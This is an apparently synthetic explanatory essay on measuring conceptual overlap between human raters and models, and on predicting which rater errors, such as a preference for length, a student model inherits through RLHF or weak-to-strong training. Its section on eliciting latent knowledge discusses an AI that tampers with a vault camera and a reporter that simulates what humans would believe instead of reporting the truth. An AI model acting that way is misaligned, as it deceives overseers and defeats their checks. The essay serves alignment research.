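# Measuring conceptual overlap between human supervisors and models to predict inherited mistakes

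## What is being compared, and how similarity is measured

Developers train AI language models partly on human judgments. People pick the better of two answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer they picked. Some of the mistakes these raters make follow a pattern. The best-known example is that they tend to pick the longer answer, so a model trained on their choices learns to pad. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced this process in WebGPT, a public collection of human choices between long answers to open questions. The raters' choices leaned only slightly towards longer answers, but a model that learned from those choices to score answers gave scores that correlated with length at 0.72. A language model trained to earn high scores then went from an average of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer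 to 230. Length is still a standard example of a bias that developers try to remove (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*).

Conceptual overlap is the degree to which two systems, here a person and a model, draw the same distinctions over a given set of inputs. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have built several tools to estimate it. If an estimate made before training could predict which human mistakes a model will pick up, developers would know where to double-check their raters' work. The supervisor is the person or model whose labels, rankings or ratings train another model, called the student.

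The prediction depends on three steps. First, a high similarity score has to mean that supervisor and student share a concept, so that both draw a certain distinction between inputs and can use it in their judgments. Second, sharing the concept has to make the supervisor's error learnable. A student that already separates long answers from short ones can learn the rule "longer wins" from a modest number of labels, but without that distinction the same labels would appear inconsistent. Third, training has to pass the error on rather than leave the student with the judgments it would have made anyway. Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. No known study with human supervisors tests the whole sequence, from measured overlap to predicted error to observed error, so the available evidence bears on individual steps.

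### How judgments become training

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the raters' choices do not train the language model directly. They train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number, R. Singhal and colleagues use the standard formula that turns two such numbers into a prediction about a rater's choice:

P(rater picks answer 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

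The reward model predicts that raters will choose each of two answers half the time if the scores are equal, and will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time if it leads by one point. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. In a second stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to get higher scores, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

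The reward model learns from the raters and the finished model learns from the reward model, so an error can grow along the way. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature of style, such as length or jargon. On average, these features correlated at −0.12 with human preferences and at +0.36 with those of a reward model. A fault in the finished model may therefore be much larger than any visible in the raters, or may even go against their preferences.

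Human supervisors are expensive to study, and the hardest questions have no answer key for grading them, so many experiments use a smaller language model as the supervisor. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels a set of questions and a stronger model trains on those labels, which simulates people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adopts this set-up from Burns and colleagues. Since the questions have known answers, experimenters can count both models' errors and train a second copy of the stronger model on the correct answers for comparison. The set-up is less realistic than studying people, because a small language model's errors need not resemble a person's, and two language models trained on much the same text may overlap far more with each other than either does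 with a human rater.

### Which errors are at issue

Suppose that raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers and get 100 wrong. If the errors come from lapses of attention, they are random noise, scattered across the pairs. Every recognisable kind of pair still has about 90% correct labels, and the correct rule fits the labels best. Now suppose that all 100 errors fall among 125 pairs that set a short correct answer against a long wrong one. The raters' overall accuracy is still 90%, but 80% of the labels in that group are wrong, so a student that can tell the group apart fits the labels best by picking the long answer there. These errors are systematic, meaning that they recur on a kind of input that the student can recognise. A student that can't tell the 125 pairs from the rest has no pattern to learn, even if the pattern is obvious to an outside observer.

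An inherited mistake is an error that the student learns from the supervisor's labels and would not make if trained on correct ones. A shared blind spot is an error that the supervisor and student make independently, so the student makes it even when trained on correct labels. For example, a person and a model may both get the same trick question wrong, the person out of haste and the model because the wrong answer was common in the text it learned from. The two kinds of error look the same in a list of the student's final errors. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to train one copy of the student on the supervisor's labels and another on correct labels, then check which errors only the first copy makes.

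Singhal and colleagues came fairly close to this when they rebalanced the WebGPT data so that the chosen answer was the longer one half the time, whether the difference in length was large or small. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, which suggests that the labels were the source. But the reward model's accuracy in predicting human choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A reward model that has learned almost nothing will not have learned to favour length either, so the drop in correlation is weaker evidence of inheritance than it seems.

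### Three meanings of overlap

It is easy to say that a supervisor and a student "overlap" and mean quite different things by it.

The rater and the model may both have the concept being taught, as when the rater wants accurate answers and the model can distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones. This overlap mostly helps, because the model can learn to aim for accuracy from labels that are usually right, and may then apply it in cases where the rater made a mistake.

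Another is that the rater and the model have the same blind spot. If neither notices when a citation is invented, their errors will coincide, and a forecast based on overlap will look successful even though the model didn't learn those errors from the rater during training.

Overlap can also mean that the student is able to predict the supervisor's errors. To do this, the student must represent whatever triggers the errors, which in the padding case is length, but it need not be prone to them itself. A model that can tell long answers from short ones and right answers from wrong ones can still learn to produce long answers if the labels reward length. This kind of overlap bears most directly on inherited mistakes, and it can be high even when the two systems share no blind spots.

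The distinction matters because overlap in the taught concept suggests the model will inherit fewer mistakes, while overlap in the features that trigger the supervisor's errors suggests it will inherit more. A single similarity score over a mixed batch of answers does not separate the two.

### Comparing representations

A representation is the pattern of internal activity, written as a vector (a list of numbers), that a system produces for an input. Researchers can read this vector directly from a language model, but for a person they must rely on brain recordings or infer from behaviour how the person organises things. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) breaks every such comparison into the same parts: the data shown to both systems, the two systems, the measurements taken of each, an optional step that converts the measurements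 into vectors, and a function that turns the two sets of vectors into one score. In the padding case, the data are answers to questions, the systems are a rater and a model, and the measurements might be similarity judgments for the rater and the activity of one network layer for the model.

The difficulty is that the two sets of vectors have no common coordinates. The 40th number in a model's vector corresponds to nothing in particular in a brain scan, or for that matter in another model. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets round this by comparing distances between items. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) put the method forward as a way to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, set out the procedure:

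1. Present the same items to both systems and record a response to each item.
2. Within each system separately, compute how far apart the responses to every two items are. A common choice is 1 minus the correlation between the two response patterns. The results form a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix.
3. Correlate the entries of one table with the matching entries of the other.

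Nili and colleagues recommend a rank correlation for the last step. It measures only whether the two systems put the pairs in the same order from close to distant, so it does not assume that a distance of 2 in a brain scan means twice a distance of 1. The table can also come from behaviour, such as people's ratings of how different two things are or how often they confuse them, which makes RSA usable with human raters. A real application involves many more comparisons than items. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* used 96 images, half of them animate, which gives 4,560 pairs for each brain region and each model.

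An invented example with four answers to one question shows how the score works and how it can mislead. Answer A is short and correct, B is long and correct, C is short and wrong, and D is long and wrong. Each of the six pairs gets a rank by distance, from 1 for the closest to 6 for the furthest apart.

| Pair | What differs | Supervisor's distance | Model's distance | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
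| AC | correctness | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| BD | correctness | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| CD | length | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| AB | length | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| BC | both | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| AD | both | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The supervisor sorts the answers first by length and the model sorts them first by correctness, so the supervisor's closest pairs match in length and the model's are both right or both wrong. This is about as large a disagreement as one could have over these four answers. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared gaps) / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pairs. Here it is 1 − 108/210, or 0.49, which many readers would call moderate similarity. All of that similarity comes from BC and AD, the pairs that differ in both length and correctness, which anyone who cares about either would place far apart. Without those two pairs, the correlation over the remaining four is −0.80.

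To apply the other measures to the same example, we can give the answers coordinates. The supervisor places each answer at plus or minus 2 on a length axis and plus or minus 1 on a correctness axis, while the model uses plus or minus 1 for length and plus or minus 2 for correctness. The distances between answers are in the same order as before, except for ties, and the RSA score is 0.50.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks, uses products in place of distances. Put one system's vectors into a matrix X, one row per item, and the other's into a matrix Y, and subtract from every column its average. The linear version of the score is

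CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is large when items that point in similar directions in one system also do so in the other. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. For the four answers, ‖YᵀX‖² is 128 and the denominator is 272, so CKA is 0.47.

Rotating all the vectors together, or enlarging them all by the same factor, leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching them in only one direction does change it, and Kornblith and colleagues argue that it should. They prove that a score that is unchanged by every invertible linear transformation gives all full-rank representations the same value once the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are items, which makes the score useless. This matters here because a language model's vectors can have thousands of dimensions and people can judge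 only so many answers. CKA avoids the problem by giving most weight to the directions along which the vectors vary most. However, a distinction that accounts for little of the variation hardly affects the score, so if raters' errors depend on such a distinction, CKA will be nearly the same whether or not two systems share it.

Procrustes distance treats each set of vectors as a shape. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, describe the version in which one centres both sets, turns or mirrors one of them until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures the gap that is left:

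d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

with Q ranging over rotations and reflections. When the two systems' vectors differ in length, the analyst first has to bring them to a common number of dimensions. Unlike the usual forms of RSA and CKA, this distance obeys the triangle inequality: if two systems are both close to a third, they cannot be very far from each other. That would be useful for sorting a large pool of raters and models into groups. For the four answers, with both shapes scaled to size 1, the distance is 0.63, where 0 means identical and 1.41 is the maximum.

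*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) helps connect Procrustes distance to the question of whether a similarity score indicates shared concepts. It proves that the distance, suitably normalised, constrains the average difference between what can be decoded from the two systems, where decoding means using a fitted rule to read some quantity off a representation. Because this guarantee applies only to the average, a particular quantity, such as the one behind a particular error, can still be readable in one system and not in the other.

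A more direct approach is to fit a linear map, that is, to predict each number in one system's vectors as a weighted sum of the numbers in the other's. Neuroscientists do this with models and brain data: they fit weights that turn a network's activity into predicted responses of neurons, or of small regions in a scan, and then check the predictions on items left out of the fitting. The usual score is the share of variance explained,

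R² = 1 − (min over B of ‖X − YB‖²) / ‖X‖²

where B is the matrix of weights. The score depends on direction. As Williams and colleagues point out, predicting X from Y generally gives a different R² from predicting Y from X. This can be informative, because a student may contain everything needed to reconstruct the supervisor's distinctions along with much else that the supervisor lacks. The left-out items are essential. With more dimensions than items, a linear map can fit almost anything perfectly.

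In the four-answer example, R² is 1.00 in both directions because halving the length axis and doubling the correctness axis turns the supervisor's vectors into the model's. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which one system devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another does the opposite. The two systems look identical under regression but very different under RSA.

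Odd-one-out judgments need no access to anyone's internals. A person sees three items and picks the one that belongs least with the other two. For a model, the experimenter computes the three distances between its vectors, finds the closest pair, and counts the remaining item as the model's choice. The score is the share of triplets on which the two choices match, which would be one in three by chance. People find this task easier than rating similarity with numbers, but the number of possible triplets grows quickly (96 images make 142,880), so experimenters have to sample. The four answers make only four triplets. From A, B and C, the supervisor picks B, the long answer, and the model picks C, the wrong answer. They also disagree on the other three triplets.

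| Measure | Score for the four answers | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, rank correlation | 0.50 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.47 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, both shapes at size 1 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Linear map, R² in either direction | 1.00 | 1 |
| Odd-one-out, matching choices | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

These numbers are all calculated correctly, but they measure different things. The linear map tests whether the same information is present on both sides, however faintly, while the odd-one-out task tests which distinction is most prominent. The linear map is arguably the better measure for predicting inherited mistakes, because a model that represents length even weakly can learn that long answers win. The perfect R² reflects this, while the failed triplets do not. The odd-one-out result is probably the better guide to what the model will do before any training, or after very little. Researchers still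 disagree about which measure to trust in general, and some have tested the measures on cases where they knew the right answer in advance.

All of the measures take the item set as given, meaning the inputs and their grouping into categories. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, stress that an analyst chooses and groups the inputs before there is any matrix to measure, so no mathematical property of the measure can repair a bad choice. If the four answers had all been equally long, for example, no measure could have revealed that both systems represent length. Anyone who wants to forecast a mistake about length has to include answers that vary in length, and so has to suspect the mistake already. This seriously limits a method meant to find errors nobody has thought of.

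### Comparing errors

The other way to compare two systems is to look at where they go wrong. Simple agreement is a poor guide, since two judges who are nearly always right will nearly always agree. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to correct for this in comparisons between people and image classifiers. Count the items on which both judges are right or both are wrong, and call their share the observed agreement. If the judges' errors were independent, the expected agreement would follow from their accuracies p₁ and p₂ alone, as p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Then

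k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A k of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative k means less. Two judges who are each 90% accurate have an expected agreement of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they agree on 90 items out of 100, k is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Each judge gets ten items wrong, and they share five of those errors, whereas independent judges would share one on average.

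When the judges differ in accuracy, as they do by design in weak-to-strong training, k can be low even if the supervisor also makes every one of the student's mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 60 items out of 100, its student is right on 90, and the supervisor is also wrong on the ten items the student misses, they agree on 70 items. The expected agreement is 0.58, so k is only 0.29, the highest value these accuracies allow.

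Goel and colleagues raise a different objection, that k treats any two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers differ. They propose a replacement that compares the answers and the probabilities the models assign to them. When raters choose between two answers, only one can be wrong, so this flaw does not affect preference data.

Error consistency also reveals little about how a system works internally. Geirhos and colleagues regard similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for two systems to be using the same strategy, just as two sorting programs can return identical lists by different methods. Muttenthaler and colleagues likewise point out that very different representations can lead to the same behaviour. A high k between a rater and a model therefore does not show that they share the concept behind the error, and it cannot replace the first step of the chain.

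It is more useful for measuring what training did, provided that the experimenter also has a student trained on correct labels. Any errors that student shares with the supervisor may reflect shared blind spots. If a copy of the student trained on the supervisor's labels shares more errors with the supervisor, and the excess is larger than repeated training runs produce by chance, the labels probably caused the excess.

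## Theory of which supervisor errors a student learns

In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) derived a formula that predicts how much a student trained on its supervisor's labels will differ from a copy trained on correct labels. The formula uses only the correct labels and the representations that the supervisor and student have beforehand. This is close to the forecast developers would want, but the formula assumes that the supervisor is a model that learned the task from correct examples and makes mistakes because its representation lacks something the task requires.

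### The projection theorem

In the theorem, the supervisor and the student have fixed representations, and training only fits a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation to a set of labels. The supervisor first fits its weights to examples with correct labels. It then labels n new inputs, and the student fits its own weights to those labels. A second copy of the student, the ceiling, fits the correct labels for the same n inputs. Training penalises large weights in all three cases (regularisation). The prediction gap is the average squared difference between the outputs of the student and the ceiling on fresh inputs.

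The formula needs a description of what each model can express. For each pair of the n inputs, multiply the two representations together number by number and add up the results. This gives an n × n table K, whose entries are large where the model treats two inputs alike. Then

P = (K/n)(K/n + cI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and c is a small constant that reflects the regularisation. Applied to any pattern of labels over the n inputs, P returns the part that the model can reproduce. It multiplies each independent pattern in K/n, of strength λ, by λ/(λ + c). If c is 0.01, a pattern of strength 1 keeps 99% of its size and a pattern of strength 0.0001 keeps 1%. P is therefore nearly a projection: it keeps the patterns along which the representation varies a lot and deletes the others. Call it P_w for the supervisor (the weaker model) and P_s for the student (the stronger one).

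Let y be the list of correct labels. The supervisor's labels are roughly P_w y, so its errors are (I − P_w)y. The student keeps whatever part of those errors it can express, which gives the theorem:

prediction gap ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

The approximation becomes exact as the number of examples grows, provided that each representation splits into a main part and a remainder. In the main part, a sample of inputs has to reflect the whole population, so that a correlation found in training also holds for new inputs. The remainder may be large, but it has to behave like noise, with about the same magnitude for every input and almost no relation between different inputs. Only the main part enters K. A representation meets these conditions if it has few effective dimensions compared to the number of examples, or if it has a few strong coordinates and very many weak random ones.

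This split explains why some errors disappear at test time. The remainder is different for each training input, so a student with enough of these faint coordinates can use them to memorise a wrong label and fit it perfectly. A new input has a different remainder, so the memorised label has almost no effect on it. Errors that follow the main part do carry over, because new inputs resemble the training inputs there.

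### A worked example

Xue and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a case simple enough to do by hand. The correct label y is a random number with average 0 and variance 1. The student's main representation is y itself, while the supervisor's is a blurred version,

q = √0.6 y + √0.4 ζ

where ζ is random, unrelated to y, and also has variance 1. The figure 0.6 is the strength of the signal. Both models have a large number of faint random coordinates as well. In terms of the padding example, y could be the quality of an answer and q its length, which goes along with quality to some extent but also reflects plain wordiness, ζ.

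The supervisor's best guess at y is √0.6 q, or about 0.6y + 0.49ζ. Its error, y minus this guess, is about 0.4y − 0.49ζ. The mean squared error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.

On the training inputs, the student reproduces these labels almost perfectly, wordiness included, because it can memorise them. On new inputs it can use only y, and it predicts about 0.6y. Its error is 0.4y, which gives a mean squared error of 0.16. The student therefore replicates 0.16 of the supervisor's mean squared error of 0.40 and avoids the other 0.24.

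The student replicates part of the supervisor's error because a supervisor with poor information keeps its guesses near the average, and the student learns this compressed scale. This is harmless for some purposes. If the task is only to say whether an answer is above or below average, the supervisor in this example is right about 78% of the time, while the student is almost always right because 0.6y and y have the same sign. A student can therefore inherit squared error without inheriting wrong judgments, which matters when the training data consist of choices between two answers.

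### More overlap can mean more inherited error or less

Keeping the same supervisor and changing what the student represents shows the limiting cases. The first row below is Xue and colleagues' example, and the other rows apply their theorem to variants of it. The CKA scores compare only the main representations. In the last row, r = √0.4 y − √0.6 ζ, which is uncorrelated with q.

| Student's main representation | CKA with supervisor | Error after correct labels | Error after supervisor's labels | Prediction gap |
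|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0.60 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| y and ζ | 0.71 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| q, as in the supervisor | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| r | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The student that represents both y and ζ can express everything in the supervisor's labels, so P_s leaves the errors unchanged and the student learns all of them. Both this student and the one that represents only y would be perfect if trained on correct labels. This student does worse than the other when trained on the supervisor's labels because it can recognise wordiness and so can learn to reward it.

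When the two models have the same representation, P_s and P_w are equal, and for an exact projection P(I − P) is 0. The supervisor's labels then add no error, because the student shares the supervisor's blind spots and would do equally badly with correct labels. With regularisation, P is no longer an exact projection, so the labels can add some error. If both models keep a pattern at half strength, the student learns half of it from correct labels but only a quarter from the supervisor's.

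The student that represents only r shares no concepts with the supervisor, so the supervisor's labels are effectively noise to it. It predicts the average every time and has an error of 1.00, whereas training on correct labels would have reduced its error to 0.60.

As CKA rises from 0 to 1 across these students, the gap falls from 0.40 to 0.16, rises back to 0.40, and then falls to 0. The theorem does not imply that more overlap leads to more inherited error, or that it leads to less.

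The theorem's result also depends on which system is the supervisor and which is the student, whereas CKA and RSA are symmetric. If the supervisor represents y and ζ and the student represents only q, CKA is still 0.71, but the supervisor now labels everything correctly and the gap is 0 instead of 0.40. A linear map can distinguish the two cases, because predicting y and ζ from q explains half of their variance, while predicting q from y and ζ explains all of q's variance. Of the commonly used measures, the linear map has the form that best suits the theorem.

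Even a directional measure leaves out y, and the gap depends on which labels are correct. People usually want a forecast precisely because they don't have those. Xue and colleagues therefore derive an upper limit that needs only the representations and the average squared size of the labels, C:

prediction gap ≤ C‖P_s(I − P_w)‖²

Here ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any pattern of labels. For the student that represents only y, the limit is 0.40 and the true gap is 0.16. A second version, which uses P_s(I − P_w)P_s and the ceiling's error, gives exactly 0.16. For the student with both y and ζ, both versions give 1.00, but the true gap is 0.40. If the projections were exact, the stretch factor would be 1 for every student whose main representation had more dimensions than its supervisor's, and the limit could not be used to rank supervisors. The limit is informative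 in practice only because regularisation makes the projections gradual, and the experimenter has to choose how gradual. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, the factor tracked students' errors closely.

A single upper limit is enough to rank supervisors, but not to identify which of their mistakes a student will learn. That requires choosing a suspected error pattern, such as giving extra credit for length, and calculating how much of it P_s preserves.

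### Disagreement and discrepancy

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had earlier obtained a simpler result from what the student does after training. They define the misfit as the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the supervisor's, and prove that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The geometric proof requires the functions the student can learn to form a convex set, meaning any blend of two of them is also in the set. Weighted sums over a fixed representation satisfy this. Training picks the function in the set closest to the supervisor. If the truth is also in the set, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90°, and the inequality follows much as in Pythagoras's theorem.

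In the worked example, the misfit is the 0.49ζ that the student does not learn. Its average square is 0.24, and 0.40 − 0.24 is indeed 0.16. The student with both y and ζ has a misfit of 0 and does not improve on its supervisor. Misfit therefore measures the supervisor errors that the student did not learn. It has to be measured on new inputs, because a student that memorises will agree with its supervisor almost completely on the training inputs.

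The inequality can fail badly when the student cannot express the truth. The student that represents only r always outputs 0, while the supervisor's labels have an average square of 0.60, so the misfit is 0.60. Subtracting that from the supervisor's error would give −0.20, but the student's actual error is 1.00. The student disagrees with the supervisor because it cannot represent the concepts behind the labels. Charikar and colleagues extend the result to students that can only approximate the truth by adding a term that grows with the shortfall. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) criticises such analyses for assuming that the truth is within the student's reach without explaining why a larger student is usually necessary. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the inequality to classification,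 using a different measure of disagreement.

Misfit can only be measured after the student has trained, which limits its use for forecasting. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the supervisor with the smallest difference between error and misfit, but this also requires knowing each supervisor's error.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, reach a conclusion that looks at first like the opposite of the projection theorem: the less supervisor and student have in common, the better the student does. They assume that both models have features good enough for the task. The supervisor errs because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels, so its weights are somewhat off. Suppose that the supervisor uses d_w feature dimensions and the student d_s, that they share d of them (a count that allows for partial overlap), and that the supervisor labels N inputs.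 The part of the error that comes from noise is then proportional to

- d_w for the supervisor
- d + (d_s/N)(d_w − d) for the student

With d_w = 50, d_s = 20, N = 1,000 and 10 shared dimensions, the student's figure is 10.8, compared with the supervisor's 50. With 20 shared dimensions, it is 20.6. The student inherits all the noise in the shared dimensions, while noise in the others is multiplied by d_s/N. Dong and colleagues explain this with the example of identifying a car's make. If the supervisor uses body shape, its mistakes are not consistently related to the logo, so a student that uses the logo averages them out.

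The two results are compatible because they involve different causes of supervisor error. When a supervisor lacks a concept, its labels omit something, and a closer match between the models usually means that less is missing relative to what the student could have learned. When a supervisor has adequate concepts but has drawn slightly wrong rules from limited experience, it passes those rules on through whatever features it shares with the student. Human raters presumably make both kinds of error. A similarity score doesn't distinguish between them on a given set of questions, so it can't establish whether a high score is good or bad.

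### Effects of training that overlap does not capture

The training procedure can change how many errors a student learns even when the representations are held constant. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a supervisor and student that use identical features and both penalise large weights. If the supervisor's penalty is too small, the supervisor overfits its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can correct some of the resulting error. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above the optimum, the student never does better than the supervisor. In both cases, the two models would be scored as identical on every measure of representational similarity.

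*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) removes the penalty altogether. Its supervisor and student are linear rules from the same set, and the student trains until it fits the supervisor's labels completely, yet it can still beat the supervisor. The result depends on how many new inputs the supervisor labels.

Training time also matters, at least when the student is a network that learns its own features. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a small nonlinear image network trained on the labels of a linear one. When data are scarce, the student fits the wrong labels, and the amount of data determines whether this harms its performance on new images. When data are plentiful, the student corrects many of the labels early in training, but training too long can undo some of that progress. So a forecast based only on the models' representations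 could be right for one stage of training and wrong for a later one.

Moniri and Hassani point out a more basic limitation in most of the earlier theory, including work by Xue, Dong, Charikar and their colleagues, which assumes that representations stay fixed. Fine-tuning a real language model usually changes them. In one of Moniri and Hassani's own models, the student learns the easy part of a task from its supervisor and retains a harder part that it learned in earlier training and could not have learned from the supervisor. An overlap score measured before fine-tuning would describe a representation that the training then changes.

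### Students that model the supervisor

In the cases so far, the student learned an error because it could express the same pattern as the supervisor. It could also learn to predict the supervisor directly, by working out what that person or model would say and giving that as its answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this possibility in a thought experiment. An AI controls a vault that holds a diamond. It predicts what the vault's camera would show after each possible action, and people judge the predicted footage. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. The AI can predict that footage correctly only if its internal state reflects the tampering.

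The developers want to extract that knowledge, so they train an extra component, the reporter, on people's answers to questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter could learn either of two rules. The direct translator reads the AI's internal state and converts it into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the footage. Both rules give the same answers when people understand the scene. When the footage misleads people into thinking the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

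Suppose that people label 10,000 scenes and get 200 wrong because the camera footage is misleading. The direct translator's answers differ from those 200 labels, while the simulator's answers match every label, so training favours the simulator. If the developers remove all 200 errors, both rules fit the data perfectly, and training on the labels doesn't favour honesty. Christiano and colleagues are mainly concerned with this second case. They set labelling mistakes aside for most of their analysis, partly because they see plausible ways to make such mistakes very rare and partly because the problem seems hard enough without them. The first case is the important one for inherited mistakes, and *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* makes the same point about any training data with predictable errors.

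The argument does not establish that training will find the simulator. A student may have no good model of its raters, or reporting what it already represents may be easier. But if the AI's concepts differ greatly from human ones, translating between them could be harder than predicting a person. A simulator has to give the same answer whenever the footage looks the same, while a translator's answer can vary with what really happened. Developers could therefore try to favor the translator by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could earn this reward without being any more truthful, by using the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the explanations that a person would find plausible.

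In terms of the projection theorem, "what the rater would say" becomes one of the patterns that the student can express, so P_s leaves the rater's labels unchanged, including the errors. This requires the student to have a concept of the rater, but not to share the rater's concepts. A system could organise scenes very differently from humans, score low on every similarity measure, and still accurately predict what people will believe. A low overlap score is therefore not evidence that a student is safe from inheriting errors in this way.

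*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI study that introduced weak-to-strong training, lists this possibility as a weakness of its method, under the name "imitation saliency". The students in the study had learned from text written by people, which would have done little to teach them features for predicting a small language model's mistakes. Future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Larger students in the experiments copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, but this trend may not hold when the supervisor is human.

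A Bayesian argument clarifies the dependence on capability. Suppose the student starts with a range of hypotheses about where the labels come from and shifts its confidence towards the ones that predict them best. One hypothesis is that labels are correct 90% of the time, with random errors. Another is a model of the rater that predicts each label, right or wrong, with 99% confidence. Each correct label favours the rater model by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and each wrong label favours it by 0.99/0.10, or 9.9. If one label in ten is wrong and the rater model predicts every label, about 44 labels are enough to overcome initial odds of a million to one against it.

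A weaker student avoids copying the rater's errors because it has no hypothesis that models the rater as a whole, including the inconsistencies. It can lack such a hypothesis even if it has all of the rater's concepts. Suppose a rater wavers between "the longer answer wins" and "the correct answer wins", in effect tossing a coin each time. A student may be able to consider either rule but have no hypothesis about someone who switches between them. It needs to be considerably more capable than the rater to model that behavior. On this view, a moderately stronger student improves on its supervisor and a much stronger one ends up copying it, at least if it keeps receiving labels.

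Real networks do not keep explicit lists of hypotheses, and developers train them on limited data for a short time. Burns and colleagues accept the limiting case, that simple training on unlimited labels should produce perfect imitation. How close actual training comes to that limit is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on how easily the network can model the rater compared with how easily it can represent the truth.

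### Errors that do not come from missing concepts

The projection theorem leaves out a large share of human error. It treats the supervisor's mistakes as whatever its representation can't express, (I − P_w)y. This suits experiments with small language models, whose labels, as Burns and colleagues note, are biased because the models lack capability. But people also make mistakes about things they understand. A rater who can tell correct answers from incorrect ones may still pick the longer answer at the end of a shift, or approve an answer because it agrees with their politics. This rater's P_w, measured properly, covers everything relevant, so the formula predicts a gap of zero even though the labels are wrong.

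Missing information causes a similar problem. The person watching the vault knows the difference between a real diamond and a fake one, and would separate the two in any similarity test that described them accurately, but the footage doesn't show which one is there. An overlap score based on fully described items would include a distinction that the person can't use while labelling.

A more general result repairs part of this. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make no assumption about why the supervisor errs. Let e be the supervisor's actual errors, whatever their source. For a student whose training amounts to an exact projection P_s,

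student's error = error after correct labels + average square of P_s e

If a rater in a hurry prefers long answers, a student that represents length learns that preference, even if the rater's concepts are correct. If tiredness causes the preference and the student can't tell which labels came from a tired rater, the student learns a weaker preference for length and applies it to all answers.

Choosing the most accurate raters, or giving them the most weight, can be the wrong policy for a particular student. In an example from Li and Cai, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two situations, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the supervisors' largest errors fall outside what the student can represent.

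However, e is unknown, and Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data can't determine it in general. In their example, u, z and v are three independent coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1. The student represents u and z but not v, and a supervisor gives the label 2u + z + v. If the correct answer is ½u + v, training turns a supervisor error of 3.25 into a student error of 4.25. If the correct answer is −½u − v, training turns a supervisor error of 11.25 into a student error of 8.25. The inputs, labels and both models are identical in the two cases, so someone without any correct answers can't tell whether the student will do better or worse than the supervisor. Representational similarity scores don't use correct answers either, so they have the same limit.

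Knowing exactly how the supervisor learned would narrow the possibilities, and the projection theorem relies on such knowledge, but nobody has it for human raters. The alternative is to have experts check a sample of the labels. Li and Cai find that the sample size needed to choose among several supervisors depends on the number of unresolved differences between the resulting students, not on the size of the student's representation. That number is always smaller than the number of supervisors, so checking could be practical for a handful of raters and a student with thousands of dimensions. However, the proof covers only students whose training is linear in the labels.

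## Experiments in which one model supervises another

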